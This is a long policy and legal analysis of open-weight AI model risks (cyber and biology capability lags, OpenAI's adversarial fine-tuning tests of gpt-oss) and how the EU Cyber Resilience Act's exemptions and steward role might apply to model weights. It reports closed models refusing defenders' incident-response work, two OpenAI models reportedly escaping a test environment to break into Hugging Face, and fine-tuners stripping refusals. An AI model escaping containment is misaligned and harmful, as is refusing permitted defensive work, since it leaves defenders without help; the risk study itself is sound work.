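On Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines the results of many tests, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. In July, AISI tested models' cybersecurity capabilities on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks where they had to carry out a long attack on their own. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got about as far as a model released almost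 seven months earlier. CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February.

The July figures in the table come from AISI and the rest from Epoch AI.

| Date | What the tests measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Short cybersecurity tasks (GLM-5.2) | 4 months |
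| July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks (GLM-5.2) | Almost 7 months |
| September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend on the test used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One plausible reason is that developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. If so, the shorter estimates understate the lag.

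An average lag also hides sudden jumps. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in cyber capability that AISI had measured. AISI could not tell from its July results whether open models would make similar jumps, and at first they did not. In one test that month, on a simulated corporate network that an expert would need about 20 hours to attack, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. On another set of 41 tasks, the strongest models gained full control of the target about 20 times on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

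GLM-5.3, which followed in August, came much closer to Mythos Preview on at least one measure. It built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The defenders had about four months before anyone could download a model about as good at building exploits.

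Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. An attacker can partly make up for using a weaker model by trying more often.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is a detailed public example of a developer trying to find out, before release, what a determined attacker could do with its model. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions: whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI counts a model as High in biology if it would give novices meaningful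 help in creating known biological threats.

Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing power but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this team, they used OpenAI's best training methods to make one version of gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and another as capable as possible in cybersecurity. They compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. For the biology tests, they also had scores from human experts.

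The biology version did best on written questions. In a test about the stages of creating a biological threat, it scored above the experts' baseline of roughly 20%. The original gpt-oss scored zero on that test because it refused to answer. But the biology version still fell short of the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after extra training aimed at this weakness. The baseline on one such test was 54%, the 80th percentile among the experts who took it.

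The biology version scored one percentage point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower on the other three internal tests. On further tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with web access. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by a small margin.

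The cybersecurity version improved little, and o3 beat it on every test. None of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries to reach a 75% success rate on professional-level hacking puzzles. Someone searching through code in private might be able to make that many attempts, but repeated failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

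OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that even the modified versions did not reach High, and the company released the model. Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk to be small but called the results noisy. Their training data was limited and their tools fairly simple, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. But they did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so those models might have been more dangerous than they appeared, which would make the risk added by gpt-oss smaller. OpenAI was already treating another closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so o3 was not the limit of what closed systems could do.

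The Centre for Future Generations objected that the comparison relied on a changing baseline and on OpenAI's internal rules, without external oversight. SecureBio provided some outside input to the tests, but OpenAI decided for itself what counted as safe enough. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and published no comparable tests.

The findings also became dated quickly. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed AISI's 20-hour simulated attack in one of ten attempts. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform PhD-level experts on some biology and chemistry tests. Even the finding that extra training added little in cybersecurity may not hold for newer models. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools. Z.ai later improved skills of this sort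 when it turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 through fine-tuning alone. Z.ai is a leading developer, not a typical attacker, but its success shows that others with a model's weights may be able to make it more capable than it was at release.

Good results in such tests offer limited reassurance. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

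### The dispute over marginal risk

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with other tools. The question is sensible, because blocking a model achieves little if several equally capable ones can already be downloaded. But the answer depends on what the release is compared with, and Zhang notes that researchers often struggle to agree on a common baseline.

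Each developer can truthfully show that its model is only slightly more capable than the last open one, but the total increase after ten releases may be large. Wallace and colleagues raised this possibility and recommended judging the absolute level of risk as well as the increase. Copies of released models never disappear, so each release permanently raises the baseline for the next. The releases most in need of scrutiny are therefore those that take open models past a dangerous threshold for the first time.

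Capability tests also miss part of what attackers gain from open weights. Someone who uses a hosted model to plan an attack does so on a company's servers, where staff may notice or later hand over the records. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that this risk had discouraged attackers from using the best models, and that GLM-5.2 removed the risk. If Saxe is right, an open model can add serious danger even if it trails the closed frontier by months, because it is the best model attackers can use unobserved. Fasano and colleagues likewise concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors, though they acknowledged that it could also help defenders.

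Evidence of actual harm is thinner. Axios reported in August 2026 that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But Blanco, citing the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, wrote in early October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. Lambert took this as a reason to doubt the case for banning open models, and it does count against predictions of immediate disaster. But a month is a short time, and attacks with a privately run model are hard to trace, so the absence of public cases is weak evidence about the longer term.

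Supporters of open release often cite a July 2026 incident in which an autonomous AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that staff detected and analysed the intrusion largely with AI. They first tried closed models, which refused much of the work, and then completed it with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's explanation that closed models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) says that the intruders were two OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment, so keeping their weights private had not prevented the harm.

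The episode shows that refusals can obstruct defenders when they most need help. It is weaker evidence that defenders need open weights, since developers of closed models could give verified security teams a less restricted model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But those developers would then decide who counts as a legitimate defender, and a small company under attack may not have time to apply for access.

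Brookings also argues that open systems can be more secure because anyone can examine them. This argument carries over well from open-source software to flaws in the model itself, but not to a capability for attack, which outsiders can study but cannot remove from other people's copies. Wider access lets more defenders search for vulnerabilities, but Zhang doubts that this will be enough. Defenders have to guard against every possible exploit because an attacker needs only one to succeed. In early polling, experts leaned towards the view that attackers will have the advantage, at least in the short term.

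Other arguments for open release have little to do with security. Researchers need weights for some kinds of safety work. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument is that open release helps prevent a concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In a post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition". Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic competes with open models, while Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more of these models.

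The last group of objections is that restriction would backfire. Santana Gomes expects that if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, demand will move to informal channels and foreign providers, where nobody can monitor it. Countries without the computing power to train their own models would also become more dependent on a few foreign companies. Santana Gomes cites the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of advanced chips past US export controls, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions on AI, but neither involved model weights. Files are much easier to smuggle than chips, which supports the argument. But someone still has to pay to train a frontier model, and that developer is much easier to find than the people who copy its files.

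Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and wants the United States to develop safer open models so that it does not leave open-weight development to China. For the EU, strict duties on European or American developers could leave users with models from companies that take those duties less seriously. This is a strong argument against a ban that only some countries enforce, but a weaker one against requiring developers to test a model before release, which would slow a careful developer much less.

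### Four questions for each legal device

The CRA's legal mechanisms were designed around flaws, and each depends on assumptions that may not hold for a dangerous capability. Four questions help to show where those assumptions may fail.

1. Can the release be corrected or withdrawn? Duties to issue updates or recall a product depend on reaching the copies in use. For open weights, the developer can reach only users who choose to cooperate.

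2. Who is harmed? A customer with a faulty product can complain, switch supplier or sue the seller. The victim of a misused capability may never find out which model the attacker used.

3. Does a regulated company stand between the developer and the harm? If a hospital buys software built on an open-weight model, the law can place duties on the software's manufacturer. If an attacker downloads the weights directly, there is no such company.

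4. Does openness help fix the problem? Where outsiders can find and repair flaws, lighter duties for those who publish may make everyone safer. Where publication itself spreads the danger, the same leniency could reward the riskiest step a developer takes.

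## The commercial-activity test: when giving software away is exempt

A manufacturer's duties under the CRA begin only when it supplies a product in the course of a commercial activity. People who give software away outside a commercial activity owe nothing under the CRA, unless they are an organisation that counts as a steward, which has light duties. The negotiators of 2023 left the boundary between commercial and non-commercial supply partly to the preamble and partly to later Commission guidance.

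### The wording of the law

A free release can still be commercial. Article 3(22) of *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the CRA, covers supply "whether in return for payment or free of charge". But the CRA's definitions do not include "commercial activity", so publishers have to look for its meaning in recitals 15 to 18.

Recital 15 describes several ways of acting commercially, including charging a price for the software. A supplier may also be acting commercially if it charges more for technical support than the support costs, uses the software to earn money from other services, or makes users hand over personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Donations can count if they exceed the cost of making and providing the software, but not if the recipient does not intend to make a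 profit. Under recital 16, a fee that only covers the running costs of a service does not by itself make the supply commercial.

Recital 18 contains the more generous rule for open-source software that the negotiators agreed in 2023. Supplying the software is not a commercial activity if the manufacturer does not monetise it. Regulators should disregard the circumstances in which it was developed and "how the development has been financed". Regular releases do not in themselves make a supplier commercial, which removes one doubt the Blue Guide had left. Non-profits are exempt if they spend everything they earn, after costs, on non-profit aims.

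Only software that meets the definition in Article 3(48) benefits from this rule. Its licence must make it "freely accessible, usable, modifiable and redistributable", and its source code must be "openly shared". According to Meshed Insights' *The CRA's Impetus To Openness* (2025), lawmakers added "openly shared" after checking with open-source developers that the phrase would have no unintended effects. Code that a company shows only to paying customers does not qualify, even under an open-source licence.

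The definition therefore affects how strict the test is for a free release. A company that gives away a program without its source code cannot rely on recital 18 and must meet the broader test in recital 15.

### The Commission's guidance of July 2026

The European Commission published a draft of its guidance in March 2026 and adopted the final version, C(2026) 5252, on 27 July. The Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* describes the guidance as non-binding, with 67 practical examples. The Cybersecurity Coalition still expects it to influence how national authorities enforce the law (*European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, 2026).

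The examples in the table come from the European Commission's March draft. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the same rules in its summary of the final version.

| Source of money | Not commercial | Commercial |
|---|---|---|
| Support | A free command-line tool whose publisher sells optional training | A paid version of an operating system that includes technical assistance |
| Donations | A tool that anyone can download and update, with a link for donations | A program whose current releases and security updates go only to donors |
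| Other services | A free code library that its publisher also builds into a paid product | A free VPN app in which users can buy access to extra servers |
| Personal data | (no example) | A free fitness app that requires users' data for targeted advertising |
| Outside funding | A free project to which a developer adds a feature that a company paid for | (no example) |

Charging for the software, or for some of its features, makes the supply commercial. A company that sells one edition and gives away another counts as the manufacturer of the paid edition only.

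The guidance is more lenient about paid support than recital 15 suggests. The test is whether people have to pay to get the software. If anyone can download it for free and support is an optional extra, the software stays exempt, apparently even if the support is profitable. This should protect NLnet Labs, whose support contracts put it at risk under the 2022 proposal, and it gives GitHub much of what it asked for in 2023. An individual who sells the software and support together can still avoid the CRA by charging only enough to recover costs, which in the draft include "reasonable living expenses".

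The Commission also says that a donation link does not show an intention to make a profit, even if the donations exceed the project's costs. Donations count as a price if users must donate to get updates or essential features, or if donors get contractual benefits. The draft adds a third case, in which the way a project organises its donations shows that it intends to make a profit systematically.

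Software that supports another business is harder to classify. The VPN app and the code library both help a publisher earn money from something else, but only the app is commercial. The difference seems to be that people buy the extra service through the app, whereas they can use the library without ever dealing with its publisher again.

Non-profits can earn money directly from their software without losing the exemption. In one of the draft's examples, search engine companies pay for placement in a free browser, and the browser remains exempt because its publisher spends the profits on non-profit aims.

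Before the guidance appeared, some open-source specialists read the recitals more strictly. ORC WG's *CRA FAQ* (2025), an unreviewed draft from an Eclipse Foundation working group, interpreted recital 15 as requiring an individual who earned money from a project to meet all of its conditions. The guidance does not bind courts, so a court could return to a stricter reading. Stefane Fermigier (2026), writing on the French site LinuxFr.org, objects that the rule on free and paid editions rests on a document the Commission can revise. The lenient approach to support and donations rests on the same document.

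### Why contributors owe nothing

Recital 18 also exempts people who contribute source code to open-source products "that are not under their responsibility". In the Commission's draft, software is the responsibility of those who "publish it and exercise primary control over its development, releases, and distribution decisions", usually the maintainers. Someone who proposes a correction has no duties under the CRA. Neither does someone with technical permission to change the code directly, as long as other people decide what to release.

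Parliament's 2023 version could have made a project commercial because its main contributors worked for companies. Under the final rule, the airline pilot in van Gulik's example can write code at weekends without affecting anyone's legal position.

Contributors are exempt because a manufacturer's duties require control over the project. A contributor cannot stop an insecure release or promise five years of updates on the project's behalf. If contributors were liable anyway, many would probably stop sending corrections, and the software would become less secure.

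This distinction suits AI models well. People who clean a dataset, fix a bug in the training code or lend computing time to a shared training run do not decide whether to publish the weights. Someone who fine-tunes a model and publishes the result does decide, and so is responsible for the new version. Similarly, under the draft, a company that licenses source code to a customer is responsible for the code it supplied but not for the customer's later adaptations.

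That division is fair when the adaptation introduces a flaw. It works less well when a fine-tuner removes a model's refusals, because the dangerous ability was already in the weights the original developer published. A duty concerning misuse would have to apply to the original developer, at least where it could have foreseen the change.

### Are model weights software?

The CRA defines software as the "computer code" in an electronic information system. In the Commission's draft, computer code generally means machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code, which people write in a programming language. Weights are numbers that a separate program uses in its calculations. They are neither kind of code, so on a narrow reading they are data. Recital 17 gives this reading some support by mentioning "software and data" as two things that people can share openly.

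The law firm BCLP reads the definition more broadly, counting as software every piece of code that lets someone give orders to a computer (*The Cyber Resilience Act’s obligations for open source software*). Weights might qualify on this view, since they determine how the program responds to an instruction. There is also a practical argument for including them, which is that a program that runs a language model is useless without the weights. The Commission's draft treats a printer and its separately downloaded driver as a single product because the printer cannot work without the driver.

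Complete AI products are easier to classify. Article 12 of the CRA covers products that are also high-risk AI systems under the AI Act, so a company that sells an app containing a model cannot avoid the CRA by arguing that the model is a file of numbers. It is less clear how to classify weights that a developer publishes alone or with a little code for running them, because neither the CRA's definitions nor the Commission's explanation of computer code settles the question. According to Orrick, the Commission has indicated that later guidance may address how the CRA and the AI Act fit together.

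If weights are software, a developer that relies on recital 18 must also show that it has openly shared the weights' source code. If "source code" here means the training code and data, Apertus's developers, who published both, would have a much stronger claim than the developers of a typical open-weight model.

A developer that published only the weights could answer with the Commission's own reasoning in the draft, which is that people need source code because they cannot practically modify or reuse software without it. Fine-tuning lets them modify a model with the weights alone. This is a respectable argument about the rule's purpose, but it stretches the term "source code" and covers only some kinds of change. The weights alone are not enough to retrain the model from scratch, which requires a particular set of documents.

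The final guidance somewhat clarifies the term "openly shared", which means that the code is publicly available. The Cybersecurity Coalition welcomed a clarification that common ways of sharing code upstream and downstream can qualify. Amanda Brock had feared that software developed in private and published later might not count, but the emphasis on public availability suggests that a model trained in private can still be openly shared.

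Staged release is harder to exempt. A developer that gives weights to a few trusted security teams before publishing them could not use the open-source rule during that period, because it would have shared the weights only with a limited group. This precaution would subject the release to the stricter ordinary test in recital 15, under which free supply by a business may well be commercial.

### Three developers and one model

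Suppose three developers each publish the weights of an equally capable model that, like GLM-5.3, can turn security fixes into working attacks. A volunteer group pays for its model with donations. A start-up gives away the weights and sells hosted access to the same model. A large technology company releases its model free because it expects some users to rent computers from its cloud business. Suppose also that a new law requires some developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release, and uses the CRA's commercial-activity test to decide which ones. Assume for now that all three releases count as open source.

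The volunteer group would be exempt, even if it received more than it spent and a wealthy sponsor paid for the entire training run. It could lose the exemption if its donations worked like a price, for example if people had to donate to get the model or if donors received contractual benefits. It could also lose the exemption if it organised donations to make a profit systematically.

The start-up's position is less clear. Its income comes from hosted access, but according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance*, software that runs remotely and that users only access is not a product under the CRA unless it supports the functions of one. The downloadable weights may be a product, but the start-up earns nothing from them directly. If people can run the model anywhere without paying, hosted access looks like an optional service, and the release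 is probably exempt. If the start-up packages the same weights in an app that offers paid access to its servers, the release looks more like the VPN in the Commission's example and is probably commercial.

The large company could make a similar argument. People can run its model on their own machines or on a competitor's cloud, so the model resembles the free code library more than the VPN app. A regulator could reply that recital 15 refers to "an intention to monetise" and mentions software platforms only as an example, so a release meant to attract cloud customers should count. The stronger the link between the model and the company's cloud, the stronger the regulator's case. Quite possibly, neither the start-up nor the large company would have to test its model.

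If the releases do not count as open source, the start-up and the company can no longer rely on recital 18 and are much more likely to be acting commercially. The volunteers would probably still be exempt, because they are not running a business.

The exemption protects volunteers who may have no staff to write technical documentation and no revenue to pay for an assessment. The threat of a fine could make them give up a useful project. Because funding does not count against them, a company that depends on their work can pay for improvements without making them manufacturers. A regulator can also apply most of the test by looking at prices, contracts and download conditions, without predicting what users will do.

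Exempting volunteers who give away ordinary software still leaves customers protected, because a company that builds a free component into a product it sells must check the component and deal with vulnerabilities in the whole product. The exemption moves the duty to a company with customers and an income. But an attacker can download a model directly, and if the developer is exempt, nobody has to examine the model before the attacker gets it.

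The three models are equally dangerous in an attacker's hands. Commercial activity may give some indication of how many people will use a model, and flaws matter more in popular products. But it is a poor guide to misuse, because one competent group can do serious harm with a model that hardly anyone else has downloaded.

The test could also discourage precautions. A developer might require people to prove their identity before downloading a model, so that it can refuse known criminals. Under the literal wording of recital 15, this would be a sign of commercial activity, because the developer would be requiring personal data as a condition of use for a purpose other than improving the security of the software itself. An otherwise identical developer that let anyone download the weights anonymously would avoid this.

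A non-profit laboratory could arrange to stay exempt by spending its profits on further research, even if its models earn large sums. The exemption makes sense for a browser, because success does not make a non-profit's browser more dangerous. But a laboratory that spends its profits on training stronger models may become more dangerous each year and still be exempt.

### Can a noncommercial group afford a frontier model?

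Defenders of the test can reply that hardly any volunteer groups train frontier models. Training one takes so much computing power and specialist labour that nearly all of them come from companies. Even the well-funded attackers OpenAI imagined in its gpt-oss study could not do it. If so few noncommercial developers can train a frontier model, the exemption would cover few such models.

This is a good answer for models trained from scratch today, but it doesn't address the start-up and the large company, which can afford to train a frontier model and may be exempt anyway. It also holds only if a group has to pay the full cost of training before it can publish something dangerous.

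Fine-tuning is the main reason to doubt that assumption. A group can start from weights that someone else paid to produce, remove the refusals or add a specialised skill, and publish the result for free. Many of the models already shared with safeguards disabled are weak, but the same methods work on stronger models as they become available. Adding skills is harder. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2 by further training alone, but it has far more expertise and computing power than a typical volunteer group. Most people who benefit from a noncommercial exemption are likely to be publishing modified models.

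Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, also lowers the cost, because the group doing it does not have to repeat all the research that produced the stronger model's abilities. The group still needs a reasonably capable model to start from and many outputs from the stronger model. A closed model's provider may notice the requests for those outputs and block them, but nobody can do this when the weights are public. Each strong open release therefore makes it easier for groups with little money to produce the next one.

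Public funding could bring noncommercial developers closer to the frontier even if costs don't fall. The European Commission's *Monitoring framework for open source*, an annex to the EU's 2026 open-source strategy, measures progress partly by the share of relevant EU funding calls that explicitly include open-source software or open models, and by the share of funded projects that promise or deliver them. These indicators show that the EU wants public money to produce open models, though not that it will pay for a frontier model. Under recital 18, regulators should ignore where the money came from, so a university consortium with a very large grant could release its model under the same exemption as a hobbyist.

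Unlike most volunteers, though, a publicly funded developer has a sponsor that can set conditions. The grant agreement could require the developer to test for dangerous capabilities before publishing any weights, and the grant could pay for the tests. These conditions would cover the consortium without placing any new duty on hobbyists, but they would not bind people who later modify the model.

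## The open-source software steward: light duties without fines

Under the commercial-activity test alone, a foundation that gives away a component used in thousands of commercial products would have no duties, even though a security flaw in the component could affect all of them. The CRA therefore creates the role of open-source software steward for organisations that keep such projects going. The rules for stewards are "light-touch and tailor-made", according to the law's preamble.

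### Who counts as a steward

To be a steward, an organisation must meet all the conditions in Article 3(14). It must be a legal person, such as a foundation, an association or a company. According to OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?*, a guide from an industry body for open source in automation, no individual can be a steward. Mike Bursell, who co-chairs a policy group at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), takes the term to cover people as well as organisations. OSADL's reading is more convincing, because the CRA defines a manufacturer as "a natural or legal person" but a steward only as a legal person. A programmer who maintains a library alone therefore has no steward's duties, however many companies depend on it.

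The organisation must also aim to support specific open-source products systematically and over a long period. Recital 19's examples of such support include hosting the code, running the platform where developers work together, governing a project and steering its development. The steward also "ensures the viability" of the product. The CRA does not define this phrase, but the recital refers to organisations that play "a main role" in keeping the software viable, so a company that once paid for a new feature should not qualify.

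The software must be intended for commercial activities, for example as a component that other companies build into products they sell. Regular contributions or funding from those companies are signs of this. Finally, the organisation must not have placed the software on the market itself, since that would make it the manufacturer.

Foundations such as Apache are obvious candidates for steward. Bursell suggests that the Linux Foundation's OpenSSF might be the steward of Sigstore, a project it supports. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a company is the steward of a free code library that it publishes and also uses in a paid product. Most open-source projects will have no steward because, as the German technology news site heise points out, they have no company or foundation behind them.

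An organisation has to check its status separately for each project. It may be the steward of one project and have no duties for another that it only hosts. The status can also change, according to OpenSSF's guide for stewards. If an organisation stops giving a project systematic support, it may stop being the steward, and it should tell the project and its users. If it starts to make money from the software, it becomes the manufacturer of the versions it publishes from then on, but not of earlier ones.

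### What a steward has to do

Article 24 mainly requires stewards to adopt a cybersecurity policy and document it in a way that an authority can verify. The policy must encourage developers to write secure software, handle vulnerabilities effectively, share what they learn about them with other open-source developers, and voluntarily report them to the authorities. It must also cover how developers record and fix vulnerabilities. Its content can vary with the steward's structure, so a small association does not need the same procedures as the Linux Foundation.

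Article 24 requires the steward to give the policy to a market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces product rules) after a reasoned request, but not to publish it. OpenSSF advises stewards to publish it anyway and to name a single contact point for vulnerability reports. Stewards must also cooperate with authorities that want to reduce the software's cybersecurity risks.

Reporting duties depend on how closely the steward is involved. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a steward that only manages a project's brand, organises events or collects donations has no duty to report exploited flaws. A steward that runs the project's servers must report severe incidents on them, such as a break-in that lets an attacker insert malicious code into a release. If it also employs engineers who work on the software, it must report flaws in the software that attackers are actively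 exploiting.

A steward has far fewer duties than a manufacturer. It does not have to carry out a conformity assessment or guarantee five years of support, and it may not put the CE mark on the software. It also has no express duty to repair flaws itself, because Article 24 requires it to foster good handling of flaws by the developers.

The policy requirement doesn't suit some projects well. Rybczynska (2025) writes in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* that the law assumes the steward imposes a policy on the project, but that many projects write and maintain their own while the steward provides coordination and servers. Projects already use the term "security policy" for documents with somewhat different contents. A steward with no power over the developers can recommend a procedure and help them follow it, but it can't promise an authority that they will.

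The Eclipse Foundation's Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group, whose members include Microsoft, Siemens, Red Hat and Bosch, tried to address this problem in a 25-page white paper. It proposes that stewards and projects work out together how to comply in a way that suits the project's usual methods. According to heise, the paper gives practical examples of setting up security rules and of handling and disclosing vulnerabilities. It leaves some questions to regulators, such as which national authority is responsible for a steward in complicated cases. It also does not help an organisation decide whether it is a steward, which the announcement of the draft, *Open Source Software Stewards and CRA Whitepaper* (2025), excluded as a goal. The group covers that question in a separate FAQ.

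### Freedom from fines

Article 64(10) exempts stewards from administrative fines for any infringement of the CRA. As first published, it referred only to the fines in paragraphs 3 to 9 of the article. This left out the highest fines, in paragraph 2, which apply to breaches of the reporting rules, among others, and stewards have some reporting duties. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) changed the reference to paragraphs 2 to 9.

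A steward cannot be fined for a missing policy or a late report, or even for giving an authority misleading information in reply to a request. A manufacturer that gives misleading information in this way can be fined up to €5 million or 1% of turnover.

An authority can still order a steward that breaks the rules to take corrective action. The order concerns the steward's own obligations, so an authority could tell a foundation without the required policy to write one. Article 24 does not let the authority stop the foundation from publishing its next version. Member states must also set penalties for infringements of the CRA, and the exemption mentions only administrative fines, so stewards might still face other national penalties.

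This leniency is sensible for a typical foundation. A fine would take money from the work that keeps the software secure, and the foundation could avoid future fines by giving up that work. Companies that use the software would then depend on an unmaintained component. Lawmakers got a contact and a documented procedure for important projects without giving foundations a strong reason to abandon them.

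### Can a manufacturer also be a steward?

Many software companies sell one edition of a program and give away another. Whether such a company can be the steward of the free edition depends partly on which language version of the CRA one reads, and all 24 versions have equal legal force. Fermigier points out that the English definition covers a legal person "other than *a* manufacturer", which appears to exclude a company that manufactures any product. OSADL likewise concludes that a steward cannot also be a manufacturer. The French text has "autre que *le* fabricant" (other than *the* manufacturer), which Fermigier takes to mean the manufacturer of the supported product. On that reading, a company could be the manufacturer of one product and the steward of another, but not both for the same product.

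The Commission's July 2026 guidance allows a company to be the manufacturer of the edition it sells and the steward of the free edition. Fermigier welcomes this for software companies but objects that neither the English nor the French text of the law supports it. His objection depends on treating the two editions as one product. The Commission's draft treated them as different products, even if their code is almost identical. If they are different products, the guidance is compatible with the French text, but a court could still prefer the stricter English reading.

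The strict reading would, oddly, leave the company with no duties for the free edition. The company would not be a steward, and it would not be the edition's manufacturer either, because giving the edition away is not a commercial activity. Letting a company be both a manufacturer and a steward therefore adds duties, which gives a court some reason to accept it. Large technology companies that publish AI model weights usually sell other software, so if selling any product prevented a company from being a steward, the companies best able to carry out a steward's duties would escape them.

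### Hosting platforms and occasional supporters

In 2023, GitHub worried that the CRA would treat code-hosting platforms as distributors. Recital 20 states that merely hosting software on an open repository, package manager or collaboration platform does not amount to making it available on the market. A platform is a distributor only if it supplies the software itself in the course of a commercial activity. A distributor must check, among other things, that the product carries the CE mark, and must stop supplying it if it has reason to believe that the product breaks the rules.

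Recital 19 lists hosting source code as a form of sustained support, but the definition of a steward also requires the host to support specific products and ensure their viability. A foundation that runs servers for its own projects may meet those conditions, whereas a general platform that accepts code from almost anyone probably does not, because it has no particular commitment to most of the projects it stores.

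Occasional supporters have a similar problem. A company might lend a project a server or let an employee review code for a few hours a month. The words "systematically" and "sustained" in the definition of a steward should exclude such a company, but the Cybersecurity Coalition complains that the final guidance does not clearly say so. The risk is modest, since the company could not be fined, but a cautious legal department might still withdraw the help, which would make the project less secure. The European Commission says it will consider further guidance as needed, so it may still settle the point.

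### A steward for open-weight models

If lawmakers created a similar role for open-weight models and made clear that it covers weights as well as source code, several of a steward's tasks would carry over with little difficulty.

| Task | Equivalent for an open-weight model | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Security policy | Published rules on testing, safeguards and reports of misuse | A policy alone does not stop a dangerous release |
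| Contact point | One address for researchers, companies and authorities | Victims may not know which model an attacker used |
| Cooperation | Answers to authorities about test results and known modified versions | Authorities cannot retrieve copies |
| Record-keeping | A record of versions, tests and known problems | Poor tests can be well documented |
| Incident reports | Reports of break-ins that could have let attackers replace the weights | Misuse of a genuine copy is not covered |

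These tasks cost little compared with training a frontier model. They would help authorities, who might otherwise learn about a problem from the press and have nobody to contact. But the tasks would need a wider purpose than Article 24 gives them. A steward's policy aims to make the product itself secure, whereas a model that writes working attacks may have no security flaw.

The duty to cooperate is slightly broader, because it concerns the "cybersecurity risks posed by" the software. The CRA defines such a risk as potential loss or disruption caused by an incident, and does not say the incident must affect the product itself. An authority could perhaps argue that a model that is good at hacking poses a cybersecurity risk to others. The definition would be much harder to apply to a model that helps someone create a biological weapon.

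How well the role works also depends on who holds it.

### The developer that publishes the weights

The developer knows most about the model and decides whether to publish it, so it is a natural choice for most of these duties. However, the CRA expects a steward to look after a project that is still being developed. An AI developer may publish a set of weights, answer questions for a few weeks and move on to its next model. Z.ai, for example, followed GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 within three months.

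A developer that gives no continuing support might not be a steward under the CRA's definition, and one that gives support could end its duties by stopping. This makes some sense for ordinary software, because users can replace a component once they learn that nobody maintains it. For a dangerous model, the same rule would reward the developer that does least after release. A law on open weights would have to make the duties begin at publication and keep some of them, such as storing test records and answering authorities, in force for a fixed number of years.

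The steward's duties are also badly timed for a frontier developer. Most of them are useful during years of maintenance, but the developer makes its most important decision before anyone has downloaded the model. If an authority found after release that the developer's testing policy was inadequate, it could order a better one, which might improve the next release but would not affect the copies already in use.

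Exempting a large company from fines is even harder to justify than exempting a small foundation, because the company can afford to test its models and may expect to profit indirectly from giving them away. Under the CRA's steward regime, it could not be fined for ignoring its testing policy or for sending an authority misleading test results.

Companies may take precautions to protect their reputations, even without penalties. OpenAI took precautions with gpt-oss, and Z.ai with GLM-5.3, without any threat of a fine under the CRA, but DeepSeek and Alibaba published no tests comparable to OpenAI's. Duties without penalties would probably lead careful developers to keep better records but change little about what the others do.

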